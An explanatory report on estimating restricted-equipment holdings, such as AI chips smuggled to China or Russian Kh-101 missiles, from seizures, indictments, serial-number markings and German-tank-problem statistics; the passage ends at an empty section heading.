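# Estimating an actor's compute and hardware holdings from seized or discovered equipment

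## What is being estimated and what evidence there is

Estimating an actor's hardware holdings means working out how much restricted equipment a government, company or smuggling network has when outsiders have seen only part of it. Most of the methods come from weapons intelligence and from statistics on populations that can't be fully counted. Analysts now apply them mainly to AI processors, especially Nvidia's. The United States restricts the sale of these processors to China, but smugglers still take them there.

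A typical case starts with a small find. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in a shipment declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The find does not directly show how many such servers the buyer already has, because the buyer never received these 30.

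### Made, shipped, delivered, held, working, in use

An actor's holdings are what it possesses on a given date. Published figures often show instead how many items were made, shipped or delivered, or how many still work or are running.

The numbers of chips ordered, approved for export and actually shipped can differ enormously. The US government cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in December 2025. By January 2026 Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than two million, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study of chip supply by the think tank IFP. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and made about 250,000 more by early March. Companies asked the Commerce Department for permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China, including a comparable AMD model, and the department approved 879,000. The licence tables, which a House committee published in November,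 label the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A Commerce official had told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. A reader looking for the number of these chips "for China" can therefore find 3.4 million, two million, 879,000 or almost none, and only the last is close to what Chinese buyers hold through legal sales.

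Sales figures by country mislead in a similar way. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics, but only about 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Singapore's prime minister said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, in remarks carried by HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

An actor's holdings can differ from the compute it can use, because some of its chips may sit in a warehouse without power or a network connection, and it may also use chips it rents from others. Chinese companies, for example, rent computing time from data centres abroad. *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI's detailed public estimate of chip smuggling to China, leaves rented chips out and counts only hardware that physically entered the country. That is the right choice for estimating holdings,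 but an estimate of what Chinese laboratories can compute would have to include the rented chips.

### The equipment and where it carries an identity

People count AI hardware by the chip, the board, the server or the rack, and reports mix these units freely. A finished AI chip is a package containing a computational die and stacks of fast memory. The manufacturer mounts the package on a circuit board, which is either a card that slots into an ordinary computer or a module for a larger machine. The usual server for training AI holds eight such modules, along with conventional processors, network adapters and power supplies. A rack is a cabinet of servers. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell racks link 72 chips into one unit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once put the system's weight at nearly 1.8 tonnes, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

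Nvidia prints a serial number on each data-centre board, and its management software can read that number from the running device, along with a longer identifier that isn't printed on any label. The server maker puts its own serial number on the chassis, often on a sticker, and the firm that assembles a rack usually numbers the rack too. A number on a sticker is much easier to change than one stored inside the device. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), US prosecutors allege that a Taiwanese broker and several associates used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers in December 2025, on the eve of a government inspection. The broker has since pleaded guilty to four counts.

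Confusing servers with chips causes an eightfold error. Thirty ordinary AI servers would contain 240 chips, but that count is little help in estimating computing power while the chip type is unknown. The October servers were worth about $12 million, while 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June were worth about $13 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The October servers were therefore worth more than twice as much each.

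Analysts add up different kinds of chips using a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. By Epoch AI's conversion, 400 of the older A100 chips equal 126 H100e.

### The holdings identity

Holdings at any date follow from what came in before it and what went out:

H = P + L + D − X − T

H stands for holdings, P for the actor's own production, L for legal imports, and D for diverted imports, which are goods moved out of a legal supply chain to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. X stands for losses through failure, destruction or confiscation, and T for transfers to others. Goods that customs officers seize from the actor's own warehouse count under X, but goods they seize in transit are never part of the sum.

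Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation for China at the end of 2025. Public allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter of what China had made or legally imported. P and L together would then be about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for D is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval (a range it gives a 90% chance of containing the true value) from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the total at the low end of that interval, a third at the median and more than half at the high end. This calculation sets X and T to zero, so any chips that have burnt out, or that their Chinese owners have sent abroad, would have to be subtracted.

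For Nvidia's own chips, P in China is effectively zero, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. Huawei's Ascend chips are harder to classify. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that some came from a Chinese foundry and some from TSMC, which was under investigation for that work. An estimator who enters the TSMC-made dies as imports and the finished Huawei chips as domestic production counts the same hardware twice.

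The estimate also depends on who the actor is. In the largest US case so far, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer of steering $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which allegedly passed most of them on to China through brokers. Despite its huge imports, that company may never have held many servers at once, so an estimate of its holdings would be very different from one for the final customer. If the actor is China as a whole, a resale between two Chinese firms doesn't change the total.

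### The kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence bears on a particular quantity, and seldom on holdings as a whole.

| Evidence | Quantity it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Seizures in transit | Items shipped that did not arrive |
| Wreckage | Items the actor once held and has since used or lost |
| Caches | Items held in one place on the day of the find |
| Captured papers | Orders, deliveries or stocks, as the actor's own staff wrote them down |
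| Indictments | Items that prosecutors allege someone shipped or diverted in a stated period |
| Market listings | Items on offer at a given date |
| Customs and sales data | Items declared at a border or billed to a customer |
| Inspections | Items present at a known site on the day of the visit |

Wreckage, caches and captured papers are mostly used as evidence about weapons. Public estimates of smuggled chips rely on the other kinds of evidence and on reporting by journalists who have interviewed brokers and seen contracts.

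Indictments give the most specific quantities, but the headline number often counts goods shipped, and fewer arrived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors state outright that $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half did. Prosecutors in the Taiwanese city of Keelung allege that 74 of 130 servers in a separate case entered China, EconoTimes reported. Using the larger figure in each case would overstate China's gain, by the prosecutors' own account. Most of these allegations have not yet gone to trial.

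Market listings describe goods that sellers still have. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged around 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing, and the implied total was about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The think tank called the data patchy and likely unreliable. It also cites a Chinese start-up founder who estimated earlier that year that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. That estimate doesn't corroborate the listings total, because it covered every H100 in the country and the listings covered only unsold stock. If both figures were about right, sellers would have been offering about as many chips as the founder's minimum for the whole country. Double counting is a more likely explanation for the high listings total, because most of the sellers whom reporters interviewed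 worked with several distributors, so the same batch could easily appear in more than one listing.

Customs data record what an exporter declares. Smugglers have relabelled chip shipments as tea or toys, and trade databases then list them that way. Sometimes the declaration identifies the chips but not their final destination. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left the United States, which did not then require a licence to export them to either country. Export statistics would list those chips under the wrong country.

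Inspections are the most direct evidence of holdings because the inspector sees the equipment, but they cover only the sites the inspector knows about. Inspectors can also mistake nonworking servers for working ones. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China.

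Evidence from the exporters' side and evidence from the Chinese market often concern the same chips, since a smuggled chip leaves a legal supply chain before it reaches a buyer. Epoch AI therefore makes two estimates of the same total, one from each kind of evidence, and compares them. Adding the two estimates would roughly double the total.

### US controls on AI chips since 2022

Whether a chip in China counts as a legal import or a diverted one depends on when it arrived, because the rules have changed repeatedly.

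On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad limits on advanced chips for China. An A100 that reached a Chinese company before then was an ordinary purchase. Nvidia responded with versions that fell just below the thresholds, and BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule replaced the interconnect speed test with one for performance density and in effect widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

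Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply. China imported almost $18 billion worth of the chip, about 220,000 H100e, before the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. An H20 that arrived in March 2025 is therefore a legal import, while an otherwise identical chip that arrived without a licence in May is a diverted one.

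In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). BIS implemented this in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

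Companies in Singapore and several neighbouring countries could buy advanced chips without a licence. The Biden administration had issued a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Much of the alleged diversion therefore began with an export that left no licence file. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related buyers. The rule took effect three days later and should give investigators a record of declared buyers, which they previously lacked.

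The same rule also covers chips bound for any data centre that rents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the legal measure of computing power, to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is the maximum output of about 750 H100s, by the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

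According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over possible diversion since 2024, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put it and six linked companies on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country, as The Straits Times reported in *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

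## Recording and decoding the markings on recovered equipment

Manufacturers number their products so that they can trace faults and supply the right spare parts. Anyone who learns how the numbers were assigned can use those on a few recovered products to work out who made them and when, and sometimes how many others exist. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division, an intelligence unit at the US embassy in London, started analysing markings from captured German equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how its analysts decoded them. German records later showed that most of the resulting production estimates were close enough to be useful.

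### Date codes on tyres

The analysts began with about 2,000 tyres, which the British had taken from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa. Each had a maker's name, a serial number and two letters for the date. Manufacturers used the letters so that dealers but not customers could tell how old a tyre was, rather than as a wartime precaution.

The analysts guessed that one letter stood for the month and the other for the year. A month code needs twelve letters and the year code probably needed only three to six, so the position with more different letters had to be the month. They then sorted each maker's tyres by serial number. If a firm numbered its tyres in one rising series, this put each year's month letters in calendar order. With smaller samples, the analysts looked for words spelled by the month letters. Fulda's months ran F-U-L-D-A-M-U-N-S-T-E-R, the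 firm's name followed by a city, and Dunlop's spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards.

The month code used by Continental, the largest maker, was harder to decode. Its twelve letters could spell Braunschweig, but sorting the tyres by serial number put the letters in a scrambled order. This seemed unlikely to be the order of the months, because dealers would have needed a code book to read it. Alternatively, the months might have followed the spelling of the word, with each month given a separate band of serial numbers. Separate bands would leave irregular jumps between one month's tyres and the next. Once the analysts had enough tyres, they found that the gaps between months varied no more than the gaps within a month. The serial numbers therefore ran continuously, and the scrambled order was correct.

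Analysts used outside evidence to work out which year each letter on the tyres stood for. Some tyre sizes were new types, and some tyres were original fittings on equipment that had its own date. A sharp fall in output identified 1939, when several firms converted to military production.

### Tank numbers in part-used blocks

The analysts had about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, many of them from captured paperwork such as log books and repair-depot records. Each tank type had its own range of numbers, regardless of who built it. Mark I tanks were numbered between 0 and 20,000, and Mark II tanks between 20,000 and 30,000. Some central authority had evidently given each maker one or more bands within a type's range.

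The tank makers skipped some numbers. Two models of the same type never shared a block of 100, which let spare-parts catalogues list models by round numbers. When a maker changed models partway through a block, it left the remaining numbers unused and started the next block. An analyst who assumed full blocks would therefore have overcounted the tanks.

The last two digits showed how much of each block the makers had used. If every block had been full, each quarter of the block would have held about 25 percent of the sample. Ruggles and Brodie give the actual shares:

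| Last two digits | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00–25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| 26–50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 51–75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 76–100 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

We can correct for this simply by assuming that makers always filled the first quarter of a block. For the Mark II, 42 percent of the sample falls in that quarter, which holds 25 tanks, so the average block holds about 60. Counting 100 tanks per block would overstate Mark II production by two-thirds. For the Mark IV, the same calculation gives about 86 tanks per block.

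Gearbox numbers did not have this problem, because each tank type used gearboxes from one or two unbroken series. A single recent tank was therefore enough to update the estimate, once the analysts had allowed for replacement gearboxes.

### Makers behind codes

After 1940, German tank assemblers replaced their names with arbitrary three-letter codes for security, but many did so carelessly. Each firm had its own style of nameplate, in copper, plastic, steel or zinc, and most kept it when they adopted the code. Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old plates and stamped "bqo" on them. Other firms redesigned the plate but kept using bands of serial numbers that the analysts had already linked to them. Army inspectors also stamped a personal number on each tank they accepted, and they kept the same stamps after the codes came in. A stamp that appeared on both named and coded tanks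 therefore identified the firm behind the code.

The analysts used the same method on a V-2 rocket that fell in Sweden before Germany began firing V-2s at England. It had hardly any makers' marks, but the nozzle had a tiny stamp from inspector 109. The Division's files showed that stamp on heavy shells with the maker's code "aux". Other "aux" ammunition had other inspectors' stamps, and some of those stamps also appeared on older ammunition marked "P\*", from before the codes. Some of the "P\*" items were special types that only Polte in Magdeburg made at the time. After the war the analysts confirmed that Polte had worked on the rocket. They could make these links because they had filed the same equipment twice, once by maker and once by inspection stamp.

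Early collectors copied markings more or less at random and missed valuable ones. The Division then drew up forms with spaces for 40 to 50 groups of markings on each type of equipment, and more than 100 for the V-1 flying bomb. It also gave field teams manuals with a photograph of each marking. The forms did not help with equipment that collectors ignored. One collector was known as "Panther-happy", after the Panther tank, while the teams recorded so few assault guns that the analysts had no numbers for many types. Their assault-gun estimates for 1942 and 1943 were 71 and 62 percent too low.

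### The Kh-101 cruise missile

Russian bombers launch the Kh-101 at targets in Ukraine, and investigators there have photographed production numbers on the wreckage. In December 2022 John Hardie, of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), used data from 16 downed missiles to estimate how fast Russia was making them, in Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia’s Kh-101 Production Capacity*. The number has 13 digits. On a missile shot down in October 2022 it was 3152632207020:

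| Digits | Example | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 315 | The maker, Raduga |
| 4–6 | 263 | Missile version (older ones have 648) |
| 7 | 2 | Second quarter |
| 8 | 2 | 2022 |
| 9–10 | 07 | Batch 7 |
| 11–13 | 020 | 20th missile in the batch |

The meaning of the date digits is well supported. In *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022), Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, reports that investigators inferred the same meaning from wreckage they examined in Kyiv. A missile with a number for late 2019 also contained a microchip labelled March 2019, which fits that reading. The meaning of the last five digits is less certain. The investigators only "believed" that these gave the batch and serial number, according to Ukrinform's *Russia attacking Ukraine with missiles manufactured this autumn*.

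Only six of the 16 entries in FDD's *Data From Downed Kh-101 ALCMs* are complete missile numbers. Seven are partial, and three come from an engine or another part.

Hardie estimated production between two missiles. One came from batch 24 of the older version, made in the second quarter of 2018. The other was the first missile of batch 11 of the newer version, downed on 23 November 2022. The highest batch number on any older missile was 34, after which the count apparently restarted. If so, Russia would have completed batches 25 to 34 of the old version and 1 to 10 of the new one. Since one missile was the 20th in its batch, Hardie assumed at least 20 in every batch. Twenty batches of 20, plus the missiles from batches 24 and 11, make 402. The longest period consistent with the dates was 1,698 days, which gives 0.24 missiles a day, or about seven a month. Some analysts had put production at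 around three a month.

Most of that result depends on the batch size. A missile numbered 020 proves only that its own batch reached 20. If each batch contained only as many missiles as its highest legible position, and batches with no legible position contained one missile each, the minimum falls from 402 to 91. Even 91 holds only if the factory skipped no batch numbers.

Hardie also assumed that the factory finished each batch before starting the next, but his own data contradict this. FDD lists a missile from batch 33 made in late 2019, one from batch 34 made in spring 2020 and another from batch 33 made that summer. Batches 9 and 10 of the new version may have been unfinished when batch 11 began. The factory may also never have completed some batches, as happened with the German tank makers' blocks. There are far too few Kh-101 numbers to check this with a table of last digits.

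The dates matter much less. Hardie chose the earliest possible start and the latest possible end. The opposite choice shortens the period to about 1,555 days and raises the daily rate by only 9 percent.

### Disguised numbers

By January 2023 Russia was grinding the numbers off some Kh-101 missiles, according to LB.ua's *Defense Express* (2024), a summary of work by the Ukrainian military magazine of that name. Numbers later reappeared in a different form. A missile fired at Kyiv on 30 August 2023 had two eights where the quarter and year should be, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *Russia invented new numbering for missiles launched at Ukraine* (2023). Defense Express suggested that the second eight might mean 2018 but could not explain the first, since a year has only four quarters.

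By January 2024 the magazine had found that subtracting five from the first of these digits gave the quarter. If the same rule applies to the year digit, two eights mean the third quarter of 2023, which is when Russia fired the missile. Conflict Armament Research's *New Kh-101 missile used to strike Kyiv children’s hospital* (2024) likewise reads the digits 7 and 9, on a missile that struck on 8 July 2024, as the second quarter of that year. An analyst's post in METIS's *Missile event in Kyiv area, Ukraine on Fri 23rd January 2026* (2026) reads 6 and 1 as the first quarter of 2026, which fits the rule if the year digit returns to zero after nine. Each of these dates falls shortly before the strike or in the same quarter, so the reading is probably right.

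Gary Somerville, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, suggested that the change might be meant to hide Russia's production rate, according to RUSI's *Russia Caught Trying to Conceal Key Detail About Its Cruise Missiles*. If so, it was poorly suited to that purpose, because the batch numbers apparently remained unencoded and are more useful than the dates for estimating production.

Press accounts of the code need checking against actual missiles. Kyiv Post, following Defense Express, reported that the number "315" appeared on missiles made around 2023, but FDD's list includes a missile with that number made in 2019.

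### What later numbers and official figures add

Later missiles provide a check on the batch size. Two of the numbers below come from War & Sanctions, a database run by HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, in the entries *Missile Kh-101 № 3152631318006* and *Missile Kh-101 №3152638829015 (used on 02.01.2024)* (2024). The others come from FDD, Kyiv Post and METIS.

| Missile number | Quarter made | Batch |
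| --- | --- | --- |
| 3152634106016 | Q4 2021 | 6 |
| 3152634211001 | Q4 2022 | 11 |
| 3152631318006 | Q1 2023 | 18 |
| 3152638829015 | Q3 2023 (disguised) | 29 |
| 3152639830011 | Q4 2023 (disguised) | 30 |
| 3152636174030 | Q1 2026 (disguised) | 74 |

The batch count rose by 19 between late 2022 and late 2023. Espreso's *Kh-101 missile production* (2025) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of about 460 missiles produced in 2023, or about 24 per batch. The count then rose by another 44, and United24 Media reported that Raduga had contracts for 525 missiles in 2024 and 700 in 2025. If Raduga delivered them all, each batch had about 28. The missile from batch 74 was number 30, so batches of 20 to 30 look about right for these years.

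The figures for 2022 fit less well. Ukraine's defence minister said that Russia had made 120 Kh-101s between 23 February and 18 November. In December Ukraine's deputy military intelligence chief said that Russia had made 240 since the invasion, and later figures for the full year were 250 to 260. Only five batches separate the missile from late 2021 and the one from late 2022. An annual total of 250 would require about 50 missiles a batch, while the minister's rate would require about 32. This seems to favour the minister's figure, but the number from late 2021 comes from a photograph that FDD rates low for clarity. Without it, the other numbers are too loosely dated to rule out either figure.

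Hardie's rate was well below actual production in 2022 on any of the official figures, which is consistent with its being a minimum. His total of 402 is closer to the official figures. Russia made 56 missiles a year before production rose to about 50 a month, according to procurement documents described in Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Kh-101 Missile Production Despite Component Shortages*. If it made 56 a year from April 2018 until the end of 2021 and then about 225 by late November 2022, the total is about 435. This is close to Hardie's total partly by luck, because the batch numbers place more than three-quarters of his missiles before 2022, while the official figures place only about half there.

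Official estimates still disagree. HUR said in July that Russia had raised its 2026 output to more than 850 missiles, making up to 70 a month (UNIAN, *Россия увеличила производство ракет Х-101*, 2026), and it later reported a monthly target above 80 (UA.News, *Russia produces more than 200 missiles each month and is building up*, 2026). A researcher at a Ukrainian state weapons-testing institute put production at 40 to 50 a month (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine attacked by missiles produced few weeks ago*). New batch numbers could help settle this. At 30 missiles a batch, making 70 a month would use 28 batch numbers a year, while making 45 would use 18. The higher rate would take the two-digit batch count from 74 to 99 by about the end of 2026. The factory would then have to restart the count or change the format, and anyone who missed the change would badly underestimate production.

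Dates of manufacture are less useful for estimating stocks. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, found 2025 dates on Iskander ballistic missiles that Russia fired in mid-2026. He inferred a stock of at least 180 to 250, or three to four months' production, according to Euromaidan Press' *Production dates on downed Russian weapons reveal country may be running on* (2026). HUR had earlier put the stock at nearly 600. Multiplying time in storage by the production rate gives the stock only if Russia fires its oldest missiles first, and a reserve that it never fires leaves no wreckage. Finding newly made Kh-101s doesn't prove that Russia has no stockpile either. Investigators began finding Kh-101s that Russia had fired within about two months of making them, but two years later, in November 2024, HUR put the number in service at about 300, according to Ukrinform's *Prior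 to latest large-scale attack, Russia had about 300 Kh-101 cruise missiles*.

### Markings on AI hardware

An AI server has markings besides the serial numbers on its boards and chassis, and replacing the outside labels changes only some of them.

| Marking | Where it is | Does it survive relabelling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server serial number | Chassis sticker, usually with a copy in the management controller | The sticker doesn't; the stored copy does unless someone rewrites it |
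| Board serial number | Board label and the board's memory | The stored copy does |
| Part number | Labels and board memory | The stored copy does, but it identifies a model, not one item |
| Date and lot codes | Surface of the chip package | Yes, unless someone grinds them off |
| Network address | Memory of each network adapter | Yes, though software can mask it |
| Unique identifier and cryptographic key | Inside the chip | Yes |

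The hardest identifier to fake is the private key held in Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips. The chip can use the key to sign a message, so another device with a copied serial number would fail this check. But an inspector needs a working, powered machine to use the key, and usually has to remove a heat sink to see the codes on the chip. Quick inspections tend to rely on stickers, so prosecutors' allegations that labels were moved to replica servers are plausible.

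A serial number is most immediately useful for tracing who first bought an item. Nvidia or a server maker can look up the buyer in its sales records and tell investigators. Outsiders can't do this, and press reports of seizures usually give quantities and values but not serial numbers.

Serial numbers can be used to estimate how many boards exist only if they rise with production, and no public source shows that Nvidia's or Huawei's do. The numbers could contain a factory code and a counter that restarts every week. Nvidia also uses several contract manufacturers, which might each have a separate band of numbers, as the tank makers did. In either case, the highest number in a sample would not be a count of the boards produced.

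The wartime test for Continental's tyres would work here too. It would require the serial numbers and chip date codes of a few dozen boards of one model. If the dates rose with the serial numbers, and the gaps between serial numbers were no more irregular between months than within them, the series would probably be continuous. Photographs from repair shops and second-hand sellers might supply the data.

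Another component might have a simpler serial-number series, as the tank gearboxes did, but it would be useful only if it went into AI servers at a known rate. Network adapters, for example, also go into many other machines. Even parts made for a single product can give a misleading count. An estimate based on V-1 components suggested that 18,000 flying bombs had been built in two months, when a shortage of sheet metal had probably limited assembly to 6,000 at most.

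### Keeping the record

The record should start with a photograph of the whole item and a close-up of every marking. Whoever copies the number should leave illegible digits blank. FDD marks illegible digits with question marks and grades most entries by the clarity of the photograph, so readers can tell that the awkward number from late 2021 may be a misreading. OSMP, an online archive of munition remnants, has separate fields for the source, reported location, condition and colour of the markings.

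An item's origin means where it was found, who held it and how it got there. Conflict Armament Research photographs each item, records the date and coordinates of the site where it documents the item, and interviews the forces in control of it. It does not base investigations on social media images, because these often don't show the markings and their origin is hard to verify. For chips, the record should also say whether the item was in transit, in a warehouse or on sale, since only some of these count towards an actor's holdings.

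The date of the find needs its own field, separate from the inspection date. On 21 November 2023, the same investigators documented seven Kh-101 missiles from attacks up to a year earlier. Recording only the inspection date would have made some of the missiles look up to a year older when fired than they were.

Duplicates arise when two people photograph one item, or when one item has several numbers. FDD's list has two entries for 5 December 2022, one with a missile number and the other with an engine number. They could be the same missile, although the engine seems to date from 2022 and the missile from 2021. A server's chassis and its eight boards should be linked in one record so that nobody counts them as nine finds. Even distinct items may not be independent samples. According to Online.ua, a Ukrainian official told reporters that all the Kh-101s Russia fired at the Kyiv region on the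 night of 14 May 2026 came from a single batch. An analyst would learn little more about the sequence of batches from ten of that attack's numbers than from one, so each record should include the incident.

Replaced parts can give an item the wrong date. The wartime analysts dated a tank's assembly to just after its newest component, which works only if nobody has since repaired the tank. Defensemirror.com's *Russia Attacking Ukraine with Missiles Assembled from Cannibalized Parts* (2023) reports that in April 2023 searchers found a Kh-101 missile with a red fuselage and mismatched serial numbers on its parts, apparently assembled from other missiles. Technicians also replace failed boards in servers, so the record should list each component's number and flag those that don't match the rest or the maker's original parts list.

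Investigators must also decide how much of a number to publish. Conflict Armament Research withheld the last five digits of the number on the hospital missile because they would uniquely identify that missile. Those digits include the batch, so outside analysts can use the published digits to date the missile but not to estimate production.

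## Estimating a total from serial numbers

If a maker numbers its products consecutively from 1, a few of those numbers are enough to estimate how many it has made. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, but it applies to anything numbered consecutively. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) reports that the mathematicians Alan Turing and Andrew Gleason discussed it in 1942 as a way to estimate how many taxis a town has.

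### The average gap

Suppose an army captures four tanks, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, and was equally likely to capture any tank in the series. There must be at least 60 tanks. To estimate how many more there are, we can count the unseen numbers below 60. There are 18 below the first tank, 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. That makes 56 unseen numbers in four gaps, an average of 14. A fifth gap runs from 60 to the end of the series. Because the captures were random, all five gaps have the same expected length, so our best guess is that the last one is also 14 long, which puts the total at 74.

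In general, k numbers with a maximum of m leave m − k unseen numbers in k gaps. Adding one average gap to the maximum gives the estimator:

N̂ = m + (m − k)/k = m + m/k − 1

A more formal derivation leads to the same formula. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, k) possible samples of k tanks, all equally likely. In C(m − 1, k − 1) of them the highest number is m, because the other k − 1 tanks must come from the m − 1 below it. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) multiplies each possible maximum by its probability and adds up the results. This gives an average maximum of k(N + 1)/(k + 1), which is 4 × 75/5 = 60 for four tanks out of 74. Replacing the average maximum with the observed one and solving for N gives the estimator.

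The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples would equal the true total. *The Distribution of Order Statistics Under Sampling Without Replacement* (O'Neill, 2022) shows that no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. It also proves that once we know the highest number and the sample size, the lower numbers add no information about the total. The lower numbers still help us check whether the sample looks random.

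The estimate depends heavily on the highest number, so misreading 60 as 80 would raise it from 74 to 99. An analyst who doubts the top number can use a lower one instead. O'Neill's general formula multiplies the j-th lowest number by (k + 1)/j and subtracts one. For the third-lowest tank, number 42, that gives 42 × 5/3 − 1 = 69. This result is less precise than the usual estimate, but it requires only that the doubtful number really was the highest.

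### How large the error can be

The variance of the estimator is

Var(N̂) = (N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2))

For four tanks out of 74, this gives a standard error of about 15. If the sample is a small part of the total, the standard error is roughly N/k, so doubling the sample nearly halves the error, whereas an ordinary survey would need four times the sample to do the same. The share of the total that the analyst has seen hardly matters, so 20 serial numbers give a standard error of about 5 percent of the total whether the factory has made 1,000 tanks or 100,000.

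An upper bound is the largest total for which the sample would still be plausible. If there were 127 tanks, the chance that all four captured tanks had numbers of 60 or less would be about (60/127)⁴, or 5 percent, so 127 is a 95% upper bound. The general formula is m × 20^(1/k), a special case of a bound that *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) derives for a robot that tracks smells. The formula allows the same number to turn up twice, which can't happen with captured tanks. An exact calculation without repeats gives 125.

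The same reasoning gives a lower end of about 61, so the 90% interval runs from 61 to 127. It extends much further above the estimate of 74 than below it, because the total can't be less than the highest number seen.

| Numbers read | Estimate | 95% upper bound | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2m | 20m | 58% |
| 2 | 1.5m | 4.5m | 35% |
| 4 | 1.25m | 2.1m | 20% |
| 10 | 1.1m | 1.35m | 9% |
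| 20 | 1.05m | 1.16m | 5% |
| 50 | 1.02m | 1.06m | 2% |

These figures hold only if the captures are independent. Ten tanks from one newly equipped battalion might have neighbouring serial numbers, and would then give the analyst much less information than the table implies for a sample of ten.

### How much the prior matters

A 95% bound describes how often the method works: over many samples, the true total would be at or below the bound 95 percent of the time. A commander may instead want to know the probability that this enemy has more than 100 tanks. That requires a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for each possible total before anyone looks at the numbers. Simon gives the resulting posterior, the updated probability that the total is n:

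P(N = n | data) ∝ prior(n) / [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)], for n ≥ m

The denominator grows quickly with n, so large totals become improbable unless the prior strongly favours them. For the four tanks, a flat prior with no upper limit gives a median of 75, almost the same as the estimator's result. The mean is 88.5, and the total has a 20% chance of exceeding 100. The 95% upper limit is 159, well above the 127 from the earlier calculation.

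The flat prior causes this difference. It makes every total equally likely, so a total between 10,000 and 20,000 has a hundred times the prior probability of one between 100 and 200. A prior proportional to 1/n gives those two ranges equal weight and brings the upper limit back down to about 125. If the analyst keeps the flat prior but knows that the factory can't have made more than 100 tanks, the median falls to 70.

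Simon tests how much the ceiling affects the estimate, using three captured tanks numbered 3, 14 and 15 from a true total of 20. With a ceiling of 35, the median is 19, and the most probable totals, with a combined probability of at least 80 percent, run from 15 to 25. Raising the ceiling to 70 increases the median only to 20 but extends the top of the range to 29. After nine more captures, the range narrows to 19 or 20.

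When investigators have only one serial number, their estimate of the total depends almost entirely on the prior. A flat prior with no upper limit gives no usable posterior, because the probabilities of ever larger totals add up without limit. Investigators therefore need outside information, such as the factory's capacity, before they can infer much about the total from the serial number.

### When the series does not start at 1

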